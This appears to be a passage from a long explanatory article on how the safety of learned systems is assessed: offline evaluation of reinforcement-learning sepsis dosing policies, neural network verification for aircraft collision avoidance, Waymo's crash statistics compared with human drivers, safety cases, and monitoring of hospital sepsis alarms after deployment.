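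If 100 stands for survival and −100 for death, and we ignore the small discount for later rewards, a value of 56.9 corresponds to a death rate of about 22 percent and a value of 84.5 to about 8 percent. If these estimates were right, better dosing of two familiar treatments would prevent almost two-thirds of deaths from the disease. According to the same paper, every attempt at a new treatment for it in the previous 10 to 15 years had failed. An effect that large is possible, but an error in the estimate is much more likely.

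The second piece of evidence was a pair of graphs in which mortality was lowest among patients whose doses were close to the AI Clinician's and rose as the doses moved away in either direction. Gottesman and colleagues had already explained why such U-shaped curves are misleading. They drew them for a learned policy, a policy that chose doses at random and one that never treated anybody. All three had the same shape, and for vasopressors the curves were indistinguishable. Very ill patients receive very large doses, which are far from what almost any policy would recommend, and many of these patients die regardless of the policy. This removes most of the graphs' value as evidence, although it doesn't prove that the AI Clinician's curves were an artefact, because the three policies came from a different model.

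Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) published the main critique, *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. Using their own model, they found that a policy of giving no drugs usually scored higher than the doctors, and argued that the same bias towards healthier patients could explain the AI policy's score. They also described a patient whose blood pressure stayed dangerously low while their version of the policy recommended questionable doses.

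Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, replied that the critics had used only 5,366 patients, all of whom had received both treatments, and that one patient proves nothing about a different model. Those objections are fair. Komorowski and colleagues agreed that the no-drug policy's score came from the healthiest patients, but denied that the AI policy benefited in the same way, because it recommends more vasopressor than doctors give. This argument is less convincing. It rules out the possibility that the policy had simply learned to withhold treatment, but the estimate still depends on the patients whose treatment happened to match the policy's recommendations, and the team did not show that these patients were as ill as the rest.

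The reply also contains two checks of the model. When the team simulated patients under the doctors' own decisions, the model predicted a death rate of 22.47 percent, and the actual rate was 22.5 percent. This is good evidence that the model describes existing practice, but it does not test predictions about a new policy. The second check found that more than 5 percent of doctors had chosen the recommended treatment in 513 of the 750 states. In the remaining 237, nearly a third, 5 percent or fewer had chosen it, so the records contain little evidence about the recommended treatment in those states.

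A more recent comparison suggests that a policy's score depends heavily on the choice of estimator. Tao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Delphi*, evaluated the AI Clinician on 4,189 patient stays from the Boston data. Its weighted importance sampling score was 0.944, which looks good. When they capped the largest weights, averaged over resampled data or used a doubly robust estimator, the scores were close to zero or negative. Tao and colleagues were promoting a competing system, but a real advantage should not disappear when a few extreme weights have less influence.

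Komorowski and colleagues described the AI Clinician in their reply as a proof of concept that was "nowhere near ready" for use as a medical device. Other design choices would need work. The four-hour time steps are long for septic shock, and Habli and colleagues note that the policy depends only on the patient's current state, so it can recommend a sudden jump in the vasopressor dose where a doctor would change it gradually.

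### Searching for known hazards

Doctors can name some doses that are probably dangerous even if nobody can tell which dose is best. Festor and colleagues, several of whom had developed the AI Clinician, used this idea to examine its safety. They followed AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems), a method from the University of York. Its users start from the harms the whole system could cause, derive safety requirements for the learned component, test the component against them, and change the model if it fails.

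The team worked with clinical experts to define four hazardous scenarios, covering both underdosing and overdosing of each treatment. Blood pressure here is mean arterial pressure, which doctors traditionally try to keep at 65 mmHg or above. Central venous pressure, measured near the heart, is a rough guide to whether the patient lacks fluid.

| Scenario | Hazardous decision | Times the situation arose | Times clinicians made the decision |
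|---|---|---|---|
| A | No vasopressor and at most 20 ml of fluid an hour, with blood pressure below 55 | 29,089 | 15,630 (54%) |
| B | Maximum vasopressor, with blood pressure above 95 | 118,869 | 2,986 (3%) |
| C | No fluid, with blood pressure of 55 or less and central venous pressure of 5 or less | 661 | 356 (54%) |
| D | Maximum fluid, with blood pressure of 75 or more, over 10 litres already retained and central venous pressure of 15 or more | 9,409 | 3,517 (37%) |

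The original AI Clinician made fewer hazardous choices than clinicians in scenarios A, B and D, but the difference in C was not statistically significant. The team then trained a new version that lost 30 points for every hazardous decision, a penalty they chose by trial and error. The table compares the three policies on 984,269 data points. A decision can fall under more than one scenario.

| Policy | Hazardous decisions | Share of data points | Estimated value |
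|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 21,489 | 2.18% | 0 |
| Original AI Clinician | 20,079 | 2.04% | 99.5 |
| AI Clinician with penalty | 18,929 | 1.92% | 90 |

The new version made 12 percent fewer hazardous decisions than clinicians did, but the penalty reduced the original AI Clinician's hazardous decisions by only 1,150, or about 6 percent. A hard rule that removed these actions from the list of options, as a safety filter does, would have eliminated all of them.

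The penalty probably did so little for two reasons. First, a policy will still choose a hazardous dose if the expected gain is more than 30 points. Second, if the new version chose one treatment per cluster, as the original did, it couldn't single out the few patients in a cluster whose blood pressure was below 55. A rule that checked each patient's actual blood pressure could identify them.

A hard rule would still need an override, because doctors sometimes raise blood pressure deliberately, for example in patients with certain kinds of bleeding around the brain. Festor and colleagues also suspect that some of the apparent underdosing occurred in patients who were otherwise fairly well, or who were dying and whose doctors had stopped active treatment. The figure for clinicians therefore overstates their mistakes and makes the AI look somewhat better by comparison.

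The two estimated values measure different things, so comparing them doesn't show how much the extra safety reduced survival, if at all. The 99.5 for the original policy counts only survival, while the 90 for the new one also includes deductions for hazardous decisions. The second number would be lower even if both policies saved the same patients. To measure any loss in survival, the team would have had to score both policies by survival alone. The paper's conclusion that the change did not harm performance may be true, but these numbers can't establish it.

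The values themselves are also hard to believe. If the survival reward still ran from −100 to 100, a value of 0 for the doctors would mean that half their patients died, but the 90-day death rate in the original data was about 19 percent. A value of 99.5 would mean that almost everyone survived. The count of hazardous decisions is more trustworthy because it doesn't require guessing what would have happened to a patient under different treatment, though it covers only the hazards that somebody thought to list.

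### When to add a second drug

Patients in septic shock usually receive norepinephrine first, and doctors may add a second vasopressor, vasopressin, if blood pressure stays too low. In a later study with a narrower question, Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues trained a policy to decide every hour whether to start vasopressin. The study, *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (OVISS), appeared in the medical journal *JAMA* in March 2025.

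This policy is easier to evaluate because each decision has two options instead of 25, and the data were broader. The team derived the policy from 3,608 patients at five California hospitals and tested it on 10,217 patients from 227 other US hospitals. The policy would have started vasopressin in 87 percent of these patients, while doctors started it in 31 percent. It would also have started the drug earlier, at a median of 4 hours after the onset of shock instead of 5, and when patients were receiving a lower dose of norepinephrine.

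Weighted importance sampling favoured the policy in the outside hospitals. The team also compared hours when the doctor's decision matched the policy with hours when it did not, adjusting for recorded differences between patients. Matching was associated with lower odds of death in hospital (odds ratio 0.81, 95 percent confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91). If that ratio applied to a whole stay with a death rate of 40 percent, it would mean about 35 deaths per 100 patients instead of 40. This effect is much more believable than the one the AI Clinician's values implied.

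Kalimouttou and colleagues made a serious effort to find out whether confounding could explain it. They first calculated an E-value, which is the smallest strength a hidden confounder would need. For a common outcome such as death in septic shock, the square root of the odds ratio approximates the ratio of risks. Turned round so that it exceeds 1, the ratio is $\sqrt{1/0.81} = 1.11$, and the E-value is

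$$1.11+\sqrt{1.11\times(1.11-1)}\approx 1.46.$$

A hidden factor would have to raise both the risk of death and the chance of disagreeing with the policy by about 46 percent to explain the whole association. Raising both by about 27 percent would be enough to move the upper end of the confidence interval to the point where the result is no longer statistically significant. Hidden factors of either strength are plausible in intensive care. The records did not include the source of the infection or how soon surgeons dealt with it, and either could have an effect that large. The paper acknowledges that an attentive medical team might also start vasopressin early and save the patient by other means.

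The team also looked for associations that should not exist. Agreement with the policy did not predict whether a patient died in an odd or an even time block, and starting vasopressin in everyone two hours after the onset of shock was not associated with mortality. The first test can expose a faulty analysis but can hardly detect the main concern, unrecorded differences in severity, because patients who are sicker than their records suggest die in odd and even time blocks alike. The second test is more informative because such differences could well have produced an association there.

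The results also depended on details of the method. The association with mortality was no longer significant when the team used two-hour steps, weighted the components of the reward equally, or discounted later rewards more heavily. After they added characteristics of the hospitals and intensive-care units, the odds ratio in the largest data set was 0.87, with an interval from 0.75 to 1.01.

The dependence on the reward is troubling because the reward's numbers are partly arbitrary. According to The Bottom Line's *OVISS*, an appraisal for intensive-care doctors, the policy gained a point for every hour a patient survived in intensive care and lost 20 for a death, with smaller rewards for improving measurements. Leaving the smaller rewards aside, the policy gets 24 points for a patient who recovers enough to leave after 24 hours, and the same for one who dies after 44 hours. In *Learning Preference-Based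 Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment*, Tan, Chan and colleagues (2026) try to avoid such choices by having a language model grade each patient's course from the discharge summary. Their policies were associated with faster recovery from shock and about the same mortality as policies trained on survival. But this evaluation also used past records, so it has the same problem with hidden confounders.

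The overlap problem also remains. Among patients for whom both the policy and the doctors chose vasopressin at some point, only 14 percent received it in the hour that the policy recommended. The Bottom Line adds that weighted importance sampling relies on cases where doctors and the policy agree, which are probably clear-cut, while advice is most useful in difficult cases. It also criticises the training algorithm for letting the policy choose, without penalty, actions that doctors had never taken in a given state.

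Trials that randomly assigned patients to vasopressin have not found a significant reduction in deaths or much benefit for the kidneys, but in OVISS, treatment that agreed with the policy was associated with less than half the odds of needing dialysis. The trials tested different rules for starting the drug, so they don't refute the policy, but a benefit this far beyond their results suggests that some confounding remains. Random assignment would resolve this because, apart from chance differences, it balances the source of infection, the attentiveness of the staff and every other hidden factor between the groups. Kalimouttou and colleagues call for a randomized trial before anyone uses the policy to treat patients.

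### Silent running and bedside studies

A policy with promising results on old records can next run silently, using live data from current patients to make recommendations that their doctors don't see. This can reveal that laboratory results arrive too late, that a blood-pressure reading is missing, or that the policy recommends strange doses for patients unlike those in its training data. It can't show whether the recommendations would have helped, because nobody follows them, so on that question the new records have the same limits as the old ones.

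The AI Clinician reached this stage in Britain. The Health Research Authority's *AI Clinician XP1* describes a plan to run the system in two groups of National Health Service hospitals without showing its output to doctors on duty. Off-duty clinicians reviewed the recommendations instead. The study received ethical approval in January 2022, and FindATrial's *AI tool for personalized sepsis treatment recommendations* lists a planned enrolment of 15. If all 15 were patients and none received a dangerous recommendation, the system could still, at 95 percent confidence, make dangerous recommendations for up to 18 percent of patients. A study of this size can find faults in the software and its data connections, but not rare errors.

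The next stage was to be a bedside study, AI Clinician XP2 (NCT05748301), in which senior doctors in four London intensive-care units would see the recommendations. The researchers planned to enrol 64 participants between February and June 2023, according to the registry entry reproduced in Syfrah (2023). For each recommendation, doctors would record whether the dose seemed too high, too low or appropriate, whether they would change their prescription, and whether they would step in if a machine were about to give that dose automatically. The researchers would also log technical failures and patients' outcomes. The study had no comparison group, so it could measure whether the system works and whether doctors accept it, but not whether it saves lives.

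It is unclear whether the study took place. Its registry entry dates from February 2023, and ClinicalTrials.Veeva's copy, *AI Clinician XP2*, still lists the study as not yet enrolling, so the study dates it gives are probably only plans. No results appear to have been published. According to the University of York's *Safety of the AI clinician*, the developers have meanwhile studied doctors' reactions in safer settings, including a simulated intensive-care unit with 40 doctors.

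Doctors' reactions to the AI's advice matter for the evaluation because patients would receive whatever doctors prescribed after seeing it. Those prescriptions amount to a third policy, different from both the doctors' old practice and the AI's recommendations, and no estimate from old records covers it. Doctors can block dangerous doses, but if they reject every surprising dose, they also block the improvements. A policy that improves on current practice has to recommend some doses that doctors would not have chosen, and *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* describes the difficulty of telling such advice apart from advice that is simply wrong.

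### Trials with random assignment

A randomised trial tests the policy, software and doctors together, but it would have to be large. With the usual 80 percent power and 5 percent significance level, researchers would need about 1,500 patients in each group to detect a fall in mortality from 40 to 35 percent, and more than 9,000 in each group to detect a fall to 38 percent. Because sepsis is so common, even the smaller effect could save many lives.

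No one appears to have reported such a trial of a learned dosing policy for sepsis. Kalimouttou and colleagues cite two other clinical uses of reinforcement learning. One adjusted insulin injections, and the other, the REINFORCE trial, chose messages to encourage people to take their medicines. Insulin dosing has advanced further because a glucose sensor shows within hours whether a dose was too large. A trial can therefore measure a policy's effect on each person many times, as the insulin-pump trials did with about 100 to 200 participants. In sepsis, the outcome that matters comes once per patient, after a long series of decisions.

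## Can a learned system be proved safe, or only tested?

A clinical trial can test a policy on only a sample of the cases it will be used for. For some neural networks, engineers can check every input in a given range at once, using neural network verification. They start with a property, which pairs a range of inputs with a condition on the outputs. A program called a verifier then tries to prove that every input in the range produces an output that meets the condition.

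### Bounding a network's output

Many networks combine weighted sums with the ReLU function, which returns its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Consider a tiny network with two inputs between 0 and 1 and the output

$$y = \text{ReLU}(x_1-x_2) + \text{ReLU}(x_2-x_1).$$

Suppose the property is that $y$ never exceeds 1.5. A million random tests would find no violation, but they would not rule one out.

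The simplest verifiers use interval bounds. The difference $x_1-x_2$ lies between −1 and 1, so the first ReLU returns a value between 0 and 1. The second does too, so $y$ is at most 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the property, because interval bounds ignore the fact that one term is zero whenever the other is positive.

Splitting the inputs into two cases solves the problem. If $x_1$ is at least as large as $x_2$, the second term is zero and the first is at most 1. If $x_2$ is larger, the first term is zero and the second is at most 1. These cases cover every input, so $y$ never exceeds 1.

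Modern verifiers also use linear bounds, which keep track of how terms depend on each other. For $z$ between −1 and 1, ReLU($z$) never rises above the straight line $(z+1)/2$. With $z = x_1-x_2$, this gives

$$y \le \frac{z+1}{2} + \frac{-z+1}{2} = 1,$$

which is the exact maximum, without any splitting. In a deeper network, the gaps between the lines and the true functions add up from layer to layer, and the verifier usually has to split after all.

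### Why splitting becomes expensive

Each ReLU is either on or off, so a network with 300 of them has up to $2^{300}$ combinations, or about $2 \times 10^{90}$. Verifiers avoid checking most of these by using branch and bound. They pick a ReLU that could be either on or off, compute bounds for both cases, discard any case in which the property already holds, and split the rest again. The search ends when no cases remain, when the verifier finds an input that breaks the property, or when time runs out.

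The amount of computation depends on how many splits in a row the proof needs. Ten splits can produce 1,024 cases, and thirty can produce about a billion. The National Academies committee gives this exponential growth as one reason precise methods are hard to apply even to medium-sized image classifiers.

### Collision-avoidance networks for aircraft

The best-known early success came in 2017, when Katz and colleagues used a verifier called Reluplex to check experimental networks for ACAS Xu, a system that tells an aircraft which way to turn to avoid another. Each of the 45 networks had 300 ReLUs in six layers. Five inputs described the situation of the two aircraft, and five outputs scored the possible advisories, such as a strong left turn or "clear of conflict". The system issued the advisory with the lowest score.

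The team wrote ten properties. One required the score for "clear of conflict" to stay below a fixed limit whenever the other aircraft was far away and much slower. Reluplex proved this for 41 networks and ran out of time on the other four. It proved most of the remaining properties but found inputs that violated some. According to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, the original runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. The competition still uses these networks and allows 116 seconds for each check.

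None of the ten properties was that two aircraft would never collide. Each covered the networks' advice in one kind of situation.

### How large a network can verifiers handle?

The 2026 competition tested tools on much larger networks, up to an image classifier with 138 million parameters, compared with about 13,000 for each ACAS Xu network. But the number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. A narrow range of inputs is much easier to check, and the 18 tasks for the large classifier ranged from changing a single pixel to slightly changing all 150,528 input values. The competition also included two vision transformers, a more complicated type of image model, with fewer than 80,000 parameters each. Their designers had kept them small to make verification feasible, and the models classified only about 60 percent of ordinary test images correctly. The National Academies committee judged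 verification to be orders of magnitude behind the best perception models.

Verifiers can also be wrong. The competition awards 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for an incorrect one, and some of its tasks contain hidden violations to catch faulty tools. An AI model, Claude Opus 4.8, largely built the second-placed verifier, vibecheck, over two months under the direction of two researchers. A tool written this quickly can be valuable, but its proofs should be checked independently.

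Many proofs treat a network as an exact mathematical function, but a computer rounds the result of each calculation. An output that the proof places just within a safety limit may therefore exceed that limit when the network runs. Engineers can reduce this risk by proving a slightly stricter property than they need.

### From the network to the aircraft

Even a flawless proof about an ACAS Xu network covers only the step from five input numbers to an advisory. If a sensor places the other aircraft 3 kilometres away when it is 2 kilometres away, the network may give advice that suits the longer distance but not the actual one. The aircraft then takes time to respond to the advisory. If two aircraft approach head-on at 200 metres per second each, they get 2 kilometres closer during a five-second delay. The other pilot may also turn in the same direction.

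To prove that the aircraft stay apart, engineers would have to add a model of how both move, limits on the sensor errors and a range of actions for the other pilot. Safety filters need the same assumptions. Such proofs exist for small systems. One benchmark in the competition concerns the stability of a simulated quadrotor under a learned controller, and its network has 275 parameters. The designers replaced the quadrotor's equations of motion with a small neural network that approximates them, so a proof covers only the approximation.

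Useful properties are harder to state for models that work from camera images. Most of the properties stated for these models concern tiny changes to particular photographs, which are very different from the changes caused by fog or a person wearing an unusual coat.

A possible remedy is to connect the model to a second network that generates its input images. In a benchmark for an aircraft that steers along a taxiway by camera, the generator turns the aircraft's position and heading, plus two numbers for variations in the scene, into a picture for the controller. The verifier then has to cover the possible values of four numbers instead of thousands of pixels. But the proof applies only to pictures the generator can produce, so it doesn't cover fog if the generator never produces foggy scenes.

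### Counting failure-free hours

Where proof is out of reach, engineers have to test. Suppose a system fails with probability $p$ in each trial and the trials are independent. The chance of $n$ trials without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. To show with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below $p$, the engineers need enough trials that a system with that rate would pass them all no more than 5 percent of the time:

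$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}.$$

The last step uses $\ln 0.05 \approx -3$ and, for small $p$, $\ln(1-p) \approx -p$. Showing that the failure rate is at most one in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. If one failure occurs, it takes about 4,700 trials.

For the aviation target of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, the rule gives three billion hours. That is about 342,000 years for one aircraft, or 34 years for 10,000 aircraft flying day and night. Aviation engineers therefore can't establish this rate by test flights alone, whether or not the aircraft contains a neural network. For conventional parts, they combine measured failure rates with an analysis of how the parts fail together.

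The rule also requires that the test conditions match those in service and that the system does not change. A million hours of testing in clear weather reveal little about how the system performs in snow. Strictly, the count starts again after every software update, unless the engineers can show that the update has not changed the relevant behaviour.

### Simulation and the search for rare failures

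Simulation makes it easy to run many trials. *TeraSim* (2025) describes a traffic simulator that its developers used to test the planning module of Autoware Universe, an open-source driving system. About 6,000 simulated runs produced 4.16 crashes per 1,000 miles, roughly 2,000 times the rate the paper gives for human drivers. The planner received perfect information about everything around it, so the result leaves out perception errors. Its accuracy also depends on whether the simulated road users behave like real ones.

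Ordinary simulation is still wasteful for a good system, because nearly every run is uneventful. Suppose a taxi meets a car running a red light on one trip in 10,000 and crashes in one of every 100 such encounters. It will crash this way about once in a million trips. Engineers could instead simulate 10,000 trips that each include a red-light runner, and would expect about 100 crashes. Multiplying that 1 percent crash rate by the 1-in-10,000 chance of meeting such a driver gives the overall rate of one in a million. Ordinary simulation would take about 100 million trips to produce as many crashes. This method is called importance sampling, and it is also used to evaluate treatment policies from patient records.

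Another technique estimates the probability of a crash in stages. The simulator runs 1,000 trips, keeps the 1 percent that came closest to a collision, and starts 1,000 new runs from the moments when they were closest, with different random events. If there are three stages and 1 percent of the runs in the last one crash, the estimated probability of a crash is $0.01^3$, or one in a million, after 3,000 runs.

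Both estimates can be badly wrong. If drivers run red lights ten times as often as the engineers assumed, the true crash rate from this cause is ten times the estimate. Neither method accounts for a danger missing from the simulator, such as a reflection that looks like open road on camera.

Engineers can also use an optimiser to look for crashes, by changing the behaviour of the simulated road users until the taxi fails. This can uncover faults worth fixing, but it doesn't measure how often they would occur, and a search that finds no crashes may have missed the situations that cause them.

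### Waymo's record on the road

Driverless taxis are a good test of how much we can learn about safety from road experience. Waymo reports that by June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The table compares their crashes with those of human drivers, regardless of who was at fault.

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference |
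|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in the Waymo or benchmark vehicle | 0.05 | 1.06 | −95% |

There were about 3 serious crashes, compared with 58 expected from the benchmark. If the benchmark is exact, a standard calculation for rare events gives a 95 percent confidence interval of 85 to 99 percent fewer serious crashes. There were about 183 crashes with any injury, compared with 1,024 expected, which gives an interval of 79 to 85 percent fewer.

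The benchmark comes from police records and mileage in the areas where Waymo operates, excluding freeways. Waymo gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. US regulators estimate that 32 percent of injury crashes go unreported, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to account for them. It makes no such correction for crashes that cause serious injuries or set off airbags.

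Kusano and colleagues published the latest peer-reviewed comparison of crash rates in 2025, using the same approach on Waymo's first 56.7 million miles. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* gives the study's main results as 85 percent fewer suspected serious injuries, 92 percent fewer pedestrian crashes and 96 percent fewer crashes at intersections.

### An independent check

Waymo's own researchers produced those figures. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) checked the company's record for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers. Their paper, which they have submitted to a journal, covers about 50 million driverless miles up to the end of 2024. The mileage data still come from Waymo, the only company that publishes enough for such a comparison.

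The main difficulty in comparing crash rates is that driverless-car companies had to report even a scraped undercarriage, while people often don't report real crashes. The researchers read every incident description and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. That left 64 Waymo crashes, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers.

| Crashes | Number for Waymo | Waymo's rate divided by the human rate | 95% confidence interval |
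|---|---|---|---|
| All police-reportable | 64 | 0.32 | 0.25–0.40 |
| With non-fatal injury | 14 | 0.19 | 0.11–0.32 |
| Single-vehicle | 4 | 0.15 | 0.06–0.40 |
| Waymo hit another car from behind | 2 | 0.09 | 0.02–0.37 |
| Another car hit Waymo from behind | 13 | 0.60 | 0.35–1.03 |
| With a cyclist | 3 | 1.19 | 0.38–3.69 |

Almost all the uncertainty comes from Waymo's small number of crashes. The human drivers had about 900,000, so their crash rate is known very precisely. If Waymo had $N$ crashes, the interval runs roughly from the ratio divided by $e^{1.96/\sqrt{N}}$ to the ratio multiplied by it. That factor is 1.28 for 64 crashes and 3.1 for the three crashes with cyclists, which are too few to show whether Waymo is better or worse than people at avoiding cyclists. In Waymo's larger data set, its rate of injury crashes with cyclists was 86 percent below the benchmark, a statistically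 significant difference.

Deciding which crashes to count is subjective, but errors in those decisions are unlikely to explain Waymo's lower crash rate. Teoh and colleagues excluded 308 driverless Waymo incidents as too minor. About 139 of those would have had to be reportable for Waymo's rate to match the human rate. Across all companies, records showed some police involvement in 16 percent of the excluded incidents. If that share of the 308 were counted, Waymo's rate would still be 44 percent below the human rate.

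The advantage was smaller in San Francisco, at 35 percent. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests this may reflect inconsistent police reporting. The choice of area may also matter, since the human figures included Oakland and other surrounding places, while Waymo drove mostly in the city. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 3 percent higher than the human rate, but that figure is based on two crashes.

The agreement between the two sources is good evidence that Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes than the average driver on these streets. The sources use very different injury rates for human drivers, 1.49 per million miles in the IIHS study and 3.77 in Waymo's, yet both find a reduction of slightly over 80 percent.

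### Objections to the comparison

The average driver is a low standard, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Teoh and colleagues acknowledge this and say a lower crash rate does not by itself make a driverless car safe. A comparison with sober, attentive drivers would be more demanding, but nobody records how many miles they drive.

Insurance data partly answer the question. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a study of liability claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles. Waymo had 86 percent fewer property damage claims and 90 percent fewer injury claims than even the newest human-driven cars, which have features such as automatic braking. Washington (2026) reports in *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments* that an association of US insurers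 still wants more data on the causes and costs of claims before its members price driverless miles differently.

About half of the Waymo cars in the IIHS sample had nobody inside, so fewer people could be hurt regardless of how well the cars drove. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) measured this effect in crashes above a certain severity, using data from all driverless operators. Someone was injured in 66 percent of the crashes with human drivers and 28 percent of the driverless crashes, but the driverless figure rose to 44 percent when the car was occupied. Empty cars therefore accounted for about 42 percent of the gap in injury rates. Waymo replies that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes with an airbag deployment fell by about as much as injury crashes. This is a strong reply, but it doesn't show how much of the reduction in injuries comes from better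 driving.

Some critics suspect that driverless cars cause others to hit them, for instance by braking abruptly. There is some reason to look into this, since Waymo's advantage over human drivers is weakest in crashes where its car is hit from behind. But its estimated rate of these crashes is still below the human rate, and Jang found no sign that driverless cars were unusually likely to be standing still when hit from behind.

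The results also apply only to one company and its operating conditions. According to Quartz (2026), analysts object that the cars keep to urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. The human benchmark covers the same cities, so the comparison is fair for those roads, but it can't predict performance on a snowy mountain pass or with another company's software. Waymo also pools data from many software versions, so millions of miles driven with older versions could hide a recent decline in performance.

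### Why deaths take longest to settle

In the places Teoh and colleagues studied, human drivers were involved in a fatal crash about once every 45 million miles. Police-reported crashes of all kinds were 184 times as common. Waymo had no fatal crashes in its 50 million miles, but an average human driver would be expected to have only 1.1 over that distance, with a 33 percent chance of having none.

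At the same rate, human drivers would have about six fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles. Waymo does not publish deaths separately because it considers its mileage too small for a statistically significant result. It has had about three crashes with serious injury or death, which suggests that between zero and three were fatal. Zero would be strong evidence of an improvement over human drivers, because a fleet with the human rate would have only a 0.25 percent chance of having no fatal crashes. Three would be weak evidence, because that fleet would have three or fewer about 15 percent of the time.

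A smaller improvement takes many more miles to detect. If Waymo's true rate of fatal crashes were half the human rate, it would need to drive about 1.2 billion miles for an 80 percent chance of a statistically significant result. If its rate were 20 percent below the human rate, Waymo would need about 8 billion miles.

Waymo has used simulation to get an earlier indication of safety. It reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated the crash, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. These results are impressive, but the sample contains only crashes that human drivers had, so it can't reveal new kinds of crash. In 2023, for example, a driverless Cruise car dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path.

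### Combining the evidence in a safety case

Before any of this experience exists, a company has to decide whether to put a car on the road. It can base that decision on a safety case, a structured argument that a particular system is acceptably safe for a particular use. UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products, requires evidence and reasoning for every claim in the argument. Waymo says it uses a safety case to decide whether its cars are ready, and treats its crash record as a later check on that decision.

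Suppose a company wants to show that its taxi will hit a pedestrian who steps out in front of it no more than once in 100 million miles. Road tests alone would take 300 million miles without such a collision. The company could instead divide the claim into parts:

- **Exposure.** Driving records show that a pedestrian steps out in front of a car about once in 10,000 miles.
- **Proof.** If the detector reports the pedestrian in time, the safety filter always stops the car, provided that the brakes and the road surface are as good as the model assumes.
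- **Tests.** The detector reports a pedestrian too late in no more than one encounter in 10,000. By the $3/p$ rule, this takes 30,000 encounters without a late report, which the company can stage on a test track or simulate.
- **Operating limits.** The taxi stays off icy roads, where the proof does not apply.

One encounter per 10,000 miles and one late report per 10,000 encounters give an estimate of one collision per 100 million miles. This argument needs far less driving than a direct test, but an error in any part of it can make the estimate wrong. For example, the staged pedestrians may be easier to detect than real ones. If people step out more often on dark, wet nights, when the detector also performs worst, multiplying the two averages underestimates the collision rate.

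A reviewer who did not build the system may spot such a gap, and the taxis' driving record may also reveal it. If the true rate were one collision per 100 million miles, the chance of four or more collisions in that distance would be about 2 percent. Four collisions would therefore be a good reason to restrict the taxis and find out which part of the argument was wrong.

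## What keeps a system safe after it has been installed?

A safety case describes a system at the time of its release. The system's performance can later decline even if nobody changes the software, because patients, equipment and working habits change. Sepsis alarms are a good example because hundreds of hospitals use them and outside researchers have checked several against patients' records.

### How performance declines

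An alarm can become less useful simply because the patients change. Suppose an alarm detects 60 percent of patients who develop sepsis and wrongly flags 10 percent of the others. If 60 of 1,000 patients have sepsis, the alarm raises 36 correct alerts and 94 false ones, so 28 percent of its alerts are correct. If the hospital starts to admit healthier patients and only 30 in 1,000 have sepsis, the share of correct alerts falls to 16 percent. Nurses then see more than five false alerts for every correct one and may start to ignore them all.

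Equipment and practice change too. If a laboratory switches from milligrams per decilitre to millimoles per litre when it reports lactate, a blood marker of poor circulation, a worrying 36 becomes a 4, which the model would treat as very low. The model may also have learned to treat an order for the test as a sign that a doctor is worried. That sign would become less reliable if, under a new guideline, nurses might measure lactate in every patient with a fever.

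Using the alarm also changes the data needed to detect its errors. Suppose 40 of every 100 flagged patients would develop sepsis without early treatment, and treatment prevents it in 20 of them. Only 20 percent of alerts will then look correct in the records, although the alarm is as good as before. Retraining the model on these records would teach it that the 20 patients whose sepsis was prevented had never been at risk.

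The records can also make an alarm look better than it is. As with COMPOSER, alerts can change which patients count as having sepsis, because the usual definition requires a culture and antibiotics. If an alert prompts a doctor to order both for a patient whose organs are failing for another reason, the false alert counts as correct. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) warn that this may have inflated their own results and say the problem has no standard solution. The records also don't show which patients both the alarm and the doctors missed, because a patient who never received antibiotics doesn't count as a case.

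A hospital could get cleaner data by withholding alerts for a small random share of patients while still recording their scores. Staff who trust the alarm may consider this unethical. The health systems that Wong and colleagues studied could not even test an old and a new alarm silently side by side, because they depended on the alerts for patient care.

### Monitoring, step by step

Input checks give the earliest warning because they don't have to wait for outcomes. Each day, software compares every input's typical value, range and share of missing entries with those from a reference period. This would catch the lactate error within a day, and it would also catch laboratory delays. Such delays matter because the alarm in the study by Wong and colleagues gives unreliable scores in a patient's first hour if no blood count is available, so 10 to 30 percent of sepsis patients had no usable score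 before they met the criteria for sepsis.

Inputs can look normal while the predictions get worse, so the hospital also has to compare past alerts with outcomes. This takes longer, since staff must wait for test results and sometimes for the end of a patient's stay. They can then calculate, for each department, the share of sepsis patients the alarm flagged in time and the share of alerts that were correct.

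Someone has to decide in advance how large a drop should trigger an investigation. If a share $p$ of alerts is normally correct and there are $n$ alerts a month, the monthly figure varies by chance with a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

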